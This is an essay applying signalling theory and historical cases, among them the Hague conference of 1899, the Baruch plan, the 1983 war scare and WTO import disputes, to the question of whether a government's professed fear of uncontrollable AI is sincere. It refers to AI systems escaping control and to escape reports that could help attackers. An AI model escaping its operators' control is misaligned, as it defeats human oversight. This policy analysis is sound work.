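A government that sincerely fears AI can give up less by stopping an AI project than one that is pretending. Suppose a project would be worth 10 to any government that could control it, but a sincere government subtracts 8 for the danger of losing control. By its own estimate, it gives up only 2 by stopping, while a pretender gives up 10. If being believed is worth 5 to each, only the sincere government will stop. A pretender would stop too if being believed were worth 12 to it, so even stopping a project can fail as a signal of sincerity.

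Some signals harm the sender only if the other side exploits them. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. For example, suppose a concession has an even chance of leading to cooperation and an even chance of being exploited, in which case either type of state loses 6. If cooperation is worth 10 to a trustworthy state and 4 to an untrustworthy one, the concession is worth 2 on average to the first and −1 to the second, so only the trustworthy state should make it.

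Scholars have long disputed whether rivals can find such signals in practice. Yoder and Haynes (2020) contrast offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, with scholars who think peaceful states can always find a signal costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. Under the separation condition, such a signal exists for only some combinations of gains and costs, so neither view can be relied on as a general rule.

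### What *Demonstrating Restraint* models

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies signalling theory to a related problem in AI. In Patell and Guest's scenario, the United States might develop AI powerful enough to overwhelm any other country, and a rival that feared this could attack first. They ask how Washington could convince the rival that it wouldn't use such an advantage to threaten the rival's survival.

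*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can sink costs by spending something now, regardless of what it does later. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to face a penalty if it breaks its word.

The game has four steps:

- The American government is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but its rival doesn't.
- It chooses whether to send a costly signal of restraint.
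- The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side $c$.
- If there is no war, the United States obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth $V$ to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one.

The first case is a sunk cost, which is money a government spends whether or not the rival believes it. A restrained government that persuades the rival avoids a war that would cost it $c$, so it will spend up to $c$. An aggressive one avoids the same war and can also exploit its advantage, which is worth $V$, so it will spend up to $c + V$. If the war would cost 10 and domination is worth 50, the limits are 10 and 60. The aggressive government will therefore spend any amount that the restrained one would.

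Tying hands doesn't reveal the government's type in the basic game either. An aggressive government can make the promise, avoid war and decide later whether to keep its word. At worst it keeps the promise and gets nothing, which is better than fighting and losing $c$. But if the penalty is at least as large as $V$, even an aggressive government will keep its word. The rival is then safe, although it still doesn't know which type it faces.

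Patell and Guest find one exception, which arises when an aggressive government would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears its rival will catch up. A large enough penalty for breaking a promise of restraint would then stop it from making one, so a promise would identify the restrained government. Sunk costs don't separate the two governments even in this case, because any that would deter the aggressive one from promising would also deter the restrained one.

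They also consider two other mechanisms from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A government must pay installment costs later whatever it does, so they fail for the same reason as sunk costs. Reducible costs are payments that a government can recover by behaving well. For example, Washington could keep many of its AI chips in a country that would seize them if Washington attacked. This works much like tying hands, but an advantage worth more than the chips would still tempt an aggressive government.

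Quek found in experiments that all four mechanisms could improve credibility when costs were high, and that reducible costs could do so even when low. Costly signals can therefore work in general. Patell and Guest's more pessimistic results come from a situation where the deceiver has the most to gain.

A signal can also be sincere when a government sends it and worthless later. Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained government becomes aggressive with probability $p$ by the time it has its advantage. If the rival would lose $V_B$ from being dominated and $c$ from going to war, it should refrain from war only if $pV_B \leq c$. If those losses are 100 and 10, the rival can accept at most a 10 per cent chance of such a change. Fear of losing control of AI could disappear in the same way, for example if a frightened president loses an election to an unworried opponent.

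Patell and Guest conclude that if a rival is certain the United States will get a decisive advantage and want to exploit it, credible restraint is difficult and might require both a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. But they think a real rival would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether it would want to exploit it. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. They call private diplomatic assurances a standard example of cheap talk, but think that officials who consistently emphasise the same goals provide some evidence of what they want.

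### What the model leaves out

Patell and Guest's games are about whether a government would abuse AI that it controls, and none of the payoffs includes the chance that the AI escapes. Any government, restrained or aggressive towards other countries, could be worried or unworried about losing control of AI, so even a perfect signal of restraint would not show whether an American warning about uncontrollable AI was sincere.

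The rival's choice also differs, because in the games it decides whether to attack, while a government that hears a warning about loss of control decides whether to slow its own development. A restrained government in the model benefits from its signal only if the rival believes it. But a government that stops a project it might lose control of becomes safer by its own estimate, even if everyone else thinks the stop is a trick.

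That extra benefit could make fear easier to demonstrate than restraint. But Patell and Guest's main difficulty returns if a pretender could overtake a rival that believed its alarm. The value of overtaking would then serve as $V$, and the pretender might again be willing to sacrifice more than a sincere government.

### Why a frightened government might hide it

A government can also lose by convincing its rival that it is frightened. Suppose a slowdown agreement would be worth 10 to a frightened government and 4 to its rival. They agree on a side payment, perhaps in trade or technology, that leaves both with the same net gain. The frightened government pays 3, because $10 - 3 = 4 + 3$. If it had convinced its rival that it saw no danger and would gain nothing from the agreement, the rival would have paid it 2 instead.

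Hiding fear in this way is risky because, if both governments do it, each may conclude that the other has no interest in an agreement, and they will lose a deal worth a combined 14. But each can hope that the other will admit its fear first.

A concession can also hurt a government in later disputes. Fearon argues that a leader may fight a destructive war rather than make a concession that leads other states to think the leader has too much to lose from using force. A government that gave up something valuable to get a slowdown might similarly expect its rival to ask for more the next time a model misbehaved, so it might prefer to look calm even when it badly wanted the agreement.

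Alarm can also reveal weakness. A government that admits it may lose control of its AI tells foreign armies that its systems could fail in a war and foreign customers that its products may be unsafe. The details that would make the admission convincing are often the ones the government most wants to keep secret. An account of how a model escaped and which safeguards failed could help an attacker cause another escape.

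Japan faced a similar problem before its 1904 war with Russia. Its leaders knew their army was better than the Russians thought. According to Fearon, the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Japan was hiding strength rather than fear, but in both cases the most convincing evidence is also the most damaging to share.

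Governments also have audiences at home to consider. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany supported Austria. Fearon explains that the chancellor didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, partly because he might have lost the support of the Social Democrats. A government that fears AI may worry that saying so will cause investors to sell shares in the companies it depends on for growth. A fall in those shares would also make it harder to pay for the data centres the government wants.

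Voters could react badly too, even those who already want AI to slow down. They may ask why the government allowed companies to build such systems, and demand restrictions that it thinks would help its rival. The government might find it easier to say nothing, or to dismiss the danger in public, as Trump has done, and deal with it in private. A government that wasn't worried could behave the same way in public.

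### How much silence reveals

If people could easily prove something and would want to, their silence is strong evidence that it isn't true. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI system can publicly prove that a defender is strong. An attacker who sees no proof concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which would reduce a strong defender's payoff from 3 to 0. The system therefore proves strength whenever it can, so its silence shows that the defender is weak.

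Fear of AI is different because officials can publish test results but can't prove what they believe about them, and they may not want to. How much an analyst can learn from silence depends on how often frightened governments would speak up. The table shows this for an analyst who starts at 50 per cent, using the two cases above and a third in which frightened governments usually hide their fear.

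| Situation | Frightened governments that profess alarm | Unafraid governments that profess alarm | Chance of fear after alarm | Chance of fear after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm is useful even without fear | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Alarm is useful only to the frightened | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Frightened governments usually hide it | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |

When 90 per cent of frightened governments speak up, silence is informative, and in the first case it changes the analyst's estimate much more than a warning does. In the third case, where most frightened governments have reasons to keep quiet, silence lowers the estimated probability that a government is frightened only from 50 to 47 per cent. The third case is probably closer to the truth for a government in the middle of hard bargaining, because a frightened government can lose so much by admitting its fear. Its silence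 is then weak evidence that it is unconcerned.

A government may fear losing control of AI and still race ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes from a model of the race that the size of the risk does not affect the decision to delay or deploy.

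In a simplified case, a government expects its rival to build the dangerous system anyway, and puts the expected loss from a catastrophe at $D$ whether or not it joins the race. If its chance of winning is worth $W$, racing is worth $W - D$ and waiting is worth $-D$. Racing is better by $W$ however large $D$ is, so a terrified government and a calm one would both race.

The calculation assumes that a second racer doesn't make the catastrophe more likely. If it does, a frightened government has more reason to wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) presents a model in which a high enough risk can make pausing a state's best choice. But in one case of the model, both states acknowledge that a race will probably end in ruin and still race, because each fears the other winning more than it fears ruin.

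## What does history show about faked alarm and real alarm?

A model can show when a government would gain by feigning alarm, but we need actual cases to learn how often governments do it. Mearsheimer found less lying between states than he had expected. He could identify so few cases that his chapter on the subject includes almost all of them. He was especially surprised by how rarely states seemed to bluff when they bargained.

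### Whom leaders lie to

Mearsheimer argues that it is hard to fool another country's leaders, and that lying to them often does more harm than good. In 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower's administration lied about sending U-2 spy planes into Soviet airspace. The Soviets produced proof, and US-Soviet relations worsened. Governments also judge rivals mostly by their military capabilities, which are easier to check than what they say about their intentions.

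Leaders lie more often to their own people, who are inclined to believe them. The National Interest's *Why U.S. Leaders Deceive Their Own People* attributes to Mearsheimer the view that this is worse in democracies, because an elected leader needs public support for a war much more than a dictator does. An elected leader who thinks a war is necessary but has only weak evidence of a threat is tempted to exaggerate. President Franklin Roosevelt lied about a clash between an American destroyer and a German submarine in 1941, hoping to bring the United States into the war against Nazi Germany. President Lyndon Johnson lied about events in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 to get Congress to support a war in Vietnam.

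According to Mearsheimer, leaders who exaggerate a threat nearly always believe in it and lie only about the particulars. Roosevelt, for example, did fear Germany, and Mearsheimer thinks he was right to. Inflated concern is therefore much more common in his book than feigned concern. If leaders behave the same way over AI, a president who overstates a model's misbehaviour to Congress is probably worried about AI.

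Mearsheimer's sample includes only lies that somebody discovered, which could skew his comparison. Suppose governments told 100 lies to each other and 50 to their own publics, and historians uncovered 10 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. Historians would count 10 lies to other governments and 30 to the public, and conclude that leaders lie three times as often to their own people, when in fact they lied to each other twice as often. These numbers are invented, but the bias is plausible because democracies have journalists and opposition politicians who want to catch their leaders lying, while a lie in a private meeting between diplomats may never come out. Mearsheimer says that he offers historical illustrations and leaves systematic tests to other scholars.

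His reasons also apply better to lies about weapons than to lies about fear. Moscow could expose a lie about the U-2 by displaying the wreckage, but a government that falsely claims to be afraid leaves no comparable evidence. He also counts only outright lies, and concedes that deception between governments would look fairly common if he included spin and concealment. His findings are therefore a modest reason to doubt that a government would invent a fear of AI to fool its rival, but hardly any reason to doubt that it would exaggerate a real one.

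### Arms control for advantage

A government can also exploit a fear without lying about it, by proposing limits that mostly bind its rival. The historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), distinguishes three aims in arms talks. Some governments want to get rid of weapons, some want to keep them but make war less likely, and some want an advantage, so they try to limit the weapons their rival is good at building without restricting their own strengths.

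Maurer's main example is the first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which President Richard Nixon signed in 1972. It capped the number of missile launchers, which the Soviet Union was building quickly, but didn't restrict the American technology for putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Nixon's officials could want that advantage and still be afraid of nuclear war, so a proposal's terms are better evidence of what a government wants than of whether its fear is real. The four cases below are hard to judge for the same reason.

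### Russia's peace conference, 1899

In August 1898 Russia's foreign minister, Mikhail Muravyov, gave foreign diplomats a message from Tsar Nicholas II. The tsar called for a conference to halt the growth of armaments, which he described as a crushing burden on the peoples of Europe.

The burden was especially heavy for Russia. It was already paying to re-equip its infantry when it learned that Austria-Hungary planned to buy quick-firing field guns, and it couldn't easily afford to match them. The war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, suggested that the two empires agree not to buy such guns for ten years. In his memoirs, the finance minister, Sergei Witte, recalled objecting that this would advertise Russia's lack of money. He preferred an appeal to every country.

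Delegates from 26 states met in The Hague in May 1899. Russia proposed freezing the size of their armies and their military budgets for five years. A German delegate replied that Germany was not collapsing under its military spending, and the conference dropped the idea. It did set up a court of arbitration and ban poison gas shells and expanding bullets.

Of the four cases, this is the closest to a pretext, although Witte wrote his account years later and liked to give himself credit. Yet Russia's concern was real. It said that the arms race was ruinously expensive, and for Russia it was. It hid how much more it would gain from a pause than its rivals would. Nicholas may also have had a nobler motive, since he reportedly knew the work of Ivan Bloch, a banker who predicted that modern firepower would turn a great war into a ruinous stalemate. Fifteen years later, the governments that had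 recognized Russia's hidden motive in 1899 were fighting the war Bloch predicted.

A state that is behind in AI and calls for a general pause could, like Russia at The Hague, have both a real complaint about the race and a private reason for raising it when it does. The comparison doesn't extend to loss of control, because nobody at The Hague worried about losing control of artillery.

### Two plans for the atom, 1946

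In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for atomic energy to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

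Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Inspection would come later, and the veto would stay.

Moscow saw the American plan as a way to preserve a monopoly, because foreign inspectors would enter Soviet territory and stop Soviet bomb work while the Americans kept their weapons and knowledge. Washington saw the Soviet plan as a way to disarm the United States while the Soviet Union built bombs in secret. Each government had good grounds for its suspicion. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. The commission endorsed Baruch's plan a few days later, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council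 never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Both governments may well have been sincere in their fear of the bomb. The scientists and officials who drafted the first version of the American plan were badly frightened of an atomic arms race. But even when both states are frightened, the leading one will want to keep its lead until it can trust the inspections, the trailing one will want the leader to disarm first, and each position will look like a trick to the other side. If Washington and Beijing ever negotiate an AI slowdown, a quarrel over who stops first will be weak evidence of whether either side fears AI.

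The two governments in 1946 at least agreed on what the danger was, because both had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. AI hasn't yet caused a disaster on that scale, so a government today can doubt both its rival's sincerity and the danger itself.

### A treaty on space weapons

In February 2008, Russia and China presented a draft treaty to ban weapons in space and the use of force against objects there. It would still have allowed countries to develop and test ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites, and it had no system for checking compliance. Thirteen months earlier, China had used such a missile to destroy one of its own weather satellites, scattering thousands of pieces of debris. The two governments revised the draft in 2014 without fixing either problem. In November 2021, Russia also destroyed an old satellite, and the crew of the International Space Station, including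 two Russians, had to shelter from the debris.

The United States had left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, so Moscow and Beijing worried that it would put interceptors in orbit. The draft would have prevented that without restricting their own way of attacking satellites, on which American forces depend heavily. Washington rejected the draft for roughly this reason, although the United States shot down one of its own failing satellites the month the draft appeared.

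Later events support both readings. In December 2022, 155 countries backed a UN resolution against destructive tests of satellite-killing missiles. Russia and China voted against it, which is hard to reconcile with a general concern for peace in space. But in January 2025 Trump ordered a missile shield that would include interceptors in orbit, so Russia and China had been worried about something real.

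The 2022 vote is the most useful part of this case because the two governments rejected a limit on a weapon they had, in a field where they had professed alarm. An analyst can look for similar offers of limits in AI, but the evidence may be harder to get. Anyone with a good radar can see a satellite break up, while a company can train a dangerous model in an ordinary-looking building.

### China and autonomous weapons, 2018

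China's position on autonomous weapons is closest to this question because it mentions machines that people can't stop. At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, the Chinese delegation said it would support a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban would cover only their use, so countries could still develop them.

China also defined these weapons very narrowly. Its position paper for the talks listed five basic characteristics of such a weapon: it is lethal, carries out its whole task without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that, so a ban on using it would barely restrict China. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese armed forces, pointed out in Lawfare that on the day of the announcement the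 Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

China may have wanted credit for supporting a ban that would not affect its own programmes. The talks worked by consensus and produced no ban, so nobody found out whether China would have signed one. But two of the five characteristics describe loss of control almost exactly. A government that feared only weapons nobody could stop, and was happy to use the others, would also have written much the same definition.

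The permission to develop such weapons is harder to explain as fear, because a machine that ignores orders to stop could be dangerous even in a test. China may have wanted to be able to study the technology or to avoid inspections of its laboratories, but a government that strongly feared losing control would probably have wanted some limits on development as well. For AI in general, an analyst should check whether Chinese proposals cover the training and testing of powerful models or only their later use.

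### The war scare of 1983

Outsiders had good reason to suspect a government's motives in these four cases. American intelligence analysts had equally good reason to suspect the Soviet Union's motives in 1983, and may have dismissed a real fear.

From about 1981, Soviet leaders warned in public and in secret meetings that the United States was seeking the ability to launch a nuclear first strike. The KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear missile attack, in a project known as RYaN or VRYaN. American Pershing II missiles were due to arrive in West Germany in late 1983. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the Soviets calculated that these would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes. They believed the missile had a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its real range was 1,800, too short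 to reach Moscow from its planned bases.

In early November 1983 the NATO allies practised releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's official documentary history reproduces a later account by Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe. He calculated that the alert order put at least 108 aircraft on thirty minutes' notice if it applied to every fighter-bomber regiment in East Germany. His commander asked whether to raise American readiness in response, and Perroots advised him to wait.

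### Why analysts called it propaganda

American analysts could see how Moscow might gain from seeming terrified. It might strengthen the peace movement in Western Europe and stop the new missiles. It might also make President Ronald Reagan look like a warmonger and hurt his chances of re-election. When the British ambassador raised the matter with the State Department, some Americans suspected Britain's motives too, thinking that the Foreign Office just wanted Reagan to tone down his speeches.

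In a formal estimate in May 1984, the intelligence agencies said they believed strongly that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". They had looked for signs that all Soviet forces were preparing for war and found none. Only selected air units had gone on alert during Able Archer, so they concluded that Moscow hadn't really expected an attack. Each of the other unusual Soviet actions seemed to them to have its own ordinary explanation. The analysts knew about the KGB's secret instructions, but thought that the propaganda had spread into the Soviet security services.

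The board later found several weaknesses in this reasoning. Nobody had seen the Soviet Union put all its forces on alert since the Second World War, so the absence of such an alert was weak evidence of calm. Some intelligence officials told the board that a worried Soviet command might have raised its readiness quietly to avoid provoking anyone, which would have looked much like no alert at all. The analysts admitted that they knew too little about the Soviet leaders' state of mind and hadn't been able to study the reaction to NATO exercises in detail. Deep in the text they conceded that the fear might conceivably be real, but they stated their main conclusion with great confidence.

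### Casey's memo

A month later William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent Reagan a different view. His warning staff had listed the Soviet government's sacrifices. It had stopped sending army trucks to help with the harvest and converted tractor factories to make tanks. It was also calling up more reservists and keeping soldiers in service longer, which annoyed them. Casey wanted to separate political bluster from acts that required large sacrifices. "None of these are trivial costs," he wrote, and he thought they made Soviet expressions of concern more credible.

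Casey was using the idea of a costly signal before anyone applied it to AI. But the costs don't prove the alarm was real, because a government that simply wanted a stronger army would also build tanks and call up reservists. The harvest is better evidence, because a country with food shortages doesn't lightly keep its army trucks in barracks when they could be bringing in crops. Even so, keeping them there suggests a general worry about being caught unprepared more than a belief that an attack was coming that month.

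Reagan called the list "really scary", but his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared an American attack, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. He also wondered why they hadn't raised the concern through diplomats. Like any government, they may have hidden any such fear to avoid looking weak. In August the agencies issued a second estimate that repeated the first one's conclusion in almost identical words.

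American judgements then shifted back and forth for years:

| Date | Who judged | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 1984 | Intelligence agencies | The war talk was propaganda |
| June 1984 | Casey's warning staff | Moscow thought the danger of war had grown |
| August 1984 | Intelligence agencies | The war talk was propaganda |
| July 1985 | Agencies, in a study of Soviet deception | Moscow probably hadn't meant its secret orders to leak, and they answered leaders' concerns |
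| December 1987 | Agencies, in a study of nuclear forces | Some leaders worried more, but the top leaders mostly didn't expect a surprise attack |
| February 1988 | Agencies, in a restricted annex | The KGB's search for signs of attack came from political concern at a high level |
| February 1990 | Advisory board | Key leaders sincerely believed that American superiority might lead to a surprise attack |

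The 1985 judgement matters because it dealt with the cleverest version of the propaganda theory, in which Moscow planted its secret orders for the West to find. The analysts thought this unlikely because Moscow couldn't have controlled when the orders leaked or what the West learned from them.

### What the 1990 report added

Perroots sent an angry letter about the episode when he retired in January 1989, and the president's intelligence advisory board decided to investigate. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It concluded that the fear had probably been real and that analysts had understated the risk in their reports to the president.

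The board considered Soviet behaviour as a whole, whereas the 1984 analysts had explained each action separately. It also noted that secret speeches and orders matched the public warnings, which would be odd if the warnings were only for foreigners. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises the board's findings on Able Archer. Soviet crews moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them. Commanders grounded almost all flights except reconnaissance from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board wrote that it had "little doubt" that the exercise worried the Soviets.

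The board also had a source that the 1984 analysts had mostly lacked. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, defected in 1985 and described the search for signs of attack. But his testimony is awkward for the board. According to Perroots, Gordievsky never believed in the threat and suspected the panic might be a political ploy inside the Soviet system. He knew nothing of the military alert. He also thought some of his own office's reports had made the hysteria worse.

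Moscow ordered its officers to report alarming signs even if they doubted them, and officials there who read the reports could take them as confirmation. Their fear would be sincere, although the officers supplying the evidence didn't share it. A government that told every ministry to report dangerous AI behaviour, and rewarded those that found the most, could frighten itself in the same way.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence, and acknowledged that some of that evidence hadn't been available in 1984. It mainly criticized the analysts' method, saying they should have set out each possible explanation, estimated how likely it was, and asked how dangerous it would be to wrongly reject it.

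### Ermarth's defence

Fritz Ermarth, the national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, wrote the May 1984 estimate and never accepted that it was a blunder. His main argument, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, was that the CIA had many of the Soviet military's "cookbooks", its plans and procedures for war, so its analysts knew what serious preparations would look like. In 1983, he said, they saw the Soviets "just rattling their pots and pans". He also told The Week, in *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, that hindsight makes it easy to second-guess the CIA.

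His first argument is strong against the idea that the Soviet Union was about to attack. It is weaker on whether Soviet leaders were afraid, since frightened people don't always follow set procedures. The estimate's confident tone was unjustified even at the time, because the analysts knew how little they knew about the Kremlin.

Robert Gates, who had asked Ermarth to write the estimate, came to see the dismissal of Soviet fears as a major intelligence failure. "I don't think the Soviets were crying wolf," he wrote, but he added that they may not have believed an attack was imminent that November. He and Ermarth largely agreed on that point, but they differed over whether Soviet leaders could have meant their warnings without expecting an immediate attack.

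### Miles and the Warsaw Pact archives

Gates, Ermarth and the board all worked mainly from Western evidence. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used records from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and other members of the Soviet alliance, and found little sign of panic over Able Archer.

The board had treated RYaN as a major reason for Soviet alarm, but Miles found that in 1983 it was still mostly a research project on using computers to predict an attack. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The KGB and its allies didn't finalize the list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, thought RYaN was a "burdensome waste of time".

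The Soviet leaders' behaviour is even stronger evidence that they didn't expect an attack. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, held an emergency meeting the next day. But its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business, and Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came up there. East German officers had known the script in advance and told their superiors that it didn't reflect NATO's real intentions. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes. Leaders who thought the exercise was cover for a real attack would hardly have ended the alert then. According to the American report, however, aircraft were grounded until the next day, so the alert may have ended slightly later than Miles suggests.

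Reviewing the article in *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) accepts Miles's conclusion and treats it as a warning about relying on American archives to explain another country's politics. Western documents showed in detail that some Americans thought the Soviets were frightened, but that isn't evidence that the Soviets were.

Miles's sources have gaps too. The KGB's central archives remain mostly closed. Many of his witnesses were former Soviet officers speaking long afterwards, and officers may not want to admit that a routine exercise scared them. The State Department's historians, who had the American files, concluded that it "remains unclear" why the Soviet military reacted as it did.

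### Which fear was real?

Much of the dispute comes from treating several fears as one. Miles presents strong evidence that Soviet leaders didn't expect an attack in November 1983. It doesn't show that they were calm about the United States, and he doesn't claim that it does.

In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the East German security chief in private that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough military superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. In June 1983, as Soviet leader, he warned a former American ambassador that war could come through miscalculation. The first remark is especially good evidence of what he believed, because he was speaking to an ally he had little reason to mislead about this.

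Most likely, Soviet leaders sincerely feared American superiority and an accidental war, didn't think that NATO was about to strike, and exaggerated the danger in public because it was useful. The 1984 analysts were therefore probably right that Soviet leaders didn't expect an imminent attack. But once the analysts had found a motive for exaggeration, they wrongly treated the rest of the Soviet alarm as propaganda. The board corrected this but probably put too much weight on the fear of a surprise attack.

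Reagan's reaction shows that correctly telling real alarm from faked alarm may change little. McFarlane recalled in 1988 that the president thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending, and planned to ignore them either way. Yet a week after Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that they were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them. McFarlane denied in 1988 that the scare had made Reagan keener on diplomacy, but The Week later listed him among the officials who thought it had.

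McFarlane's disbelief is the part of this story most relevant to AI. He knew his own government wouldn't attack, so he found it hard to imagine that anyone sincerely thought it would. An American official who trusts American laboratories could wrongly assume that China is feigning concern when it warns that those laboratories might lose control of their systems. A Chinese official who is sure the Party can shut down any machine could make the same mistake about an American warning.

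The Soviets, however, feared an enemy, while fear of uncontrollable AI is partly fear of one's own machines. Fear of AI may also leave fewer signs. American satellites and listening posts could detect grounded aircraft, and analysts could find out that the army had not sent its trucks to help with the harvest. If a frightened government quietly told a company to stop training a model, a rival government might not notice.

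## Which tests can separate a pretext from a real fear?

Analysts are less likely to repeat the mistakes of 1984 if they decide in advance what a frightened government would do that a pretender wouldn't. Six tests can help when a government says it fears losing control of AI, although a clever pretender can pass any of them and a frightened government can fail.

### Do the limits bind the government that proposes them?

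A government that fears uncontrollable AI should accept limits on its own strengths, because its own most advanced systems are among those that might escape. A government feigning that fear will aim the limits at its rival's strengths. For instance, American companies have far more computing power, so a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model would mostly restrict the United States. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a ban on open weights would mostly restrict China. Each proposal would be more convincing if it came from the country it would hurt.

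A government that is feigning fear can seem sincere by offering a limit that it expects its rival to refuse. Suppose the limit would do the government 20 units of harm if it took effect, and the offer would bring 3 units of benefit through good publicity. If the government sees a 5 per cent chance that the rival will accept, the expected harm is 1 unit, so it will make the offer. Above 15 per cent, the expected harm exceeds the benefit, so it will not. A rival that suspects a bluff should therefore appear interested in the offer. A government can also seem sincere by giving up something it never wanted, as China may have done in 2018 with its narrow definition of autonomous weapons.

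A frightened government can fail a test of sincerity because it thinks the other side's laboratories are more careless and wants to stop them first. Governments also tend to open negotiations with selfish demands, whatever they believe. The terms a government finally accepts are better evidence than its first proposal of whether its fear is real.

### Does the government treat similar risks alike?

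An AI system that ignores its operators is dangerous no matter who built it, so a government that really fears uncontrollable AI should treat an ally's model as strictly as a rival's if the two behave the same way in tests. A government that is feigning this fear has reason to be strict with its rival and lenient with everyone else.

Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, makes a complaint of this kind about Anthropic's model Mythos. Some institutions got full access while others got little or none, and Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University, thinks the division follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. But institutions with similar safety records may not pose similar risks, since a foreign army with a good record might still use Mythos for cyberattacks.

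Trade lawyers have been deciding which risks are comparable since the 1990s. Countries may block imports to protect the health of people, animals and plants, which tempts them to invent health reasons for keeping out competitors. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have an agreement against this, the SPS Agreement. To win under its Article 5.5, a complaining country has to establish three things:

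- The other country protects itself more strictly in one situation than in a comparable one.
- The difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable.
- The result is discrimination or "a disguised restriction on international trade".

A panel hears the case first, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body. Two of that body's 1998 rulings show how much the third point matters.

### Salmon and herring

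Australia banned imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon, saying they might carry diseases that would spread to Australian fish. Canada complained, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a panel's finding that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. Australia had let in live ornamental fish and frozen herring for bait, often without controls. The evidence suggested both were at least as risky as salmon. Australia disputed the comparison, but the Appellate Body held that products were comparable if they shared the risk of even one of the diseases at issue.

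The panel called the inconsistency a "warning signal" rather than proof, and looked for others. One was the size of the difference, since Australia banned one product and tolerated the rest. Another was the lack of a proper risk assessment. The government's report covered 24 diseases but in places only described what might happen, without estimating how likely it was.

The panel also compared the final 1996 report with a 1995 draft. The draft had recommended letting the salmon in under certain conditions, but the final report recommended keeping the ban and didn't properly explain the change. The panel suspected that the government had given in to pressure to protect the Australian salmon industry. It also doubted that Australia controlled the movement of salmon within the country as strictly as it controlled imports, though the Appellate Body gave this doubt little weight.

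The Appellate Body removed one item from the panel's list, discrimination between salmon and the other fish, because it restated the first warning signal. Intelligence analysts should likewise avoid counting one inconsistency twice. The remaining factors together were still enough. Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new import guidelines, which Canada also challenged, according to Taylor's *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines* (2000).

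### Hormones and piglets

The European Communities, now the European Union, banned farmers from using certain hormones to make cattle grow faster and banned imports of meat from treated cattle, saying the hormones might cause cancer. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones widely, complained. Europe still allowed farmers to feed piglets carbadox and olaquindox, two antibacterial drugs that also promote growth, although experts had identified carbadox as a cause of cancer.

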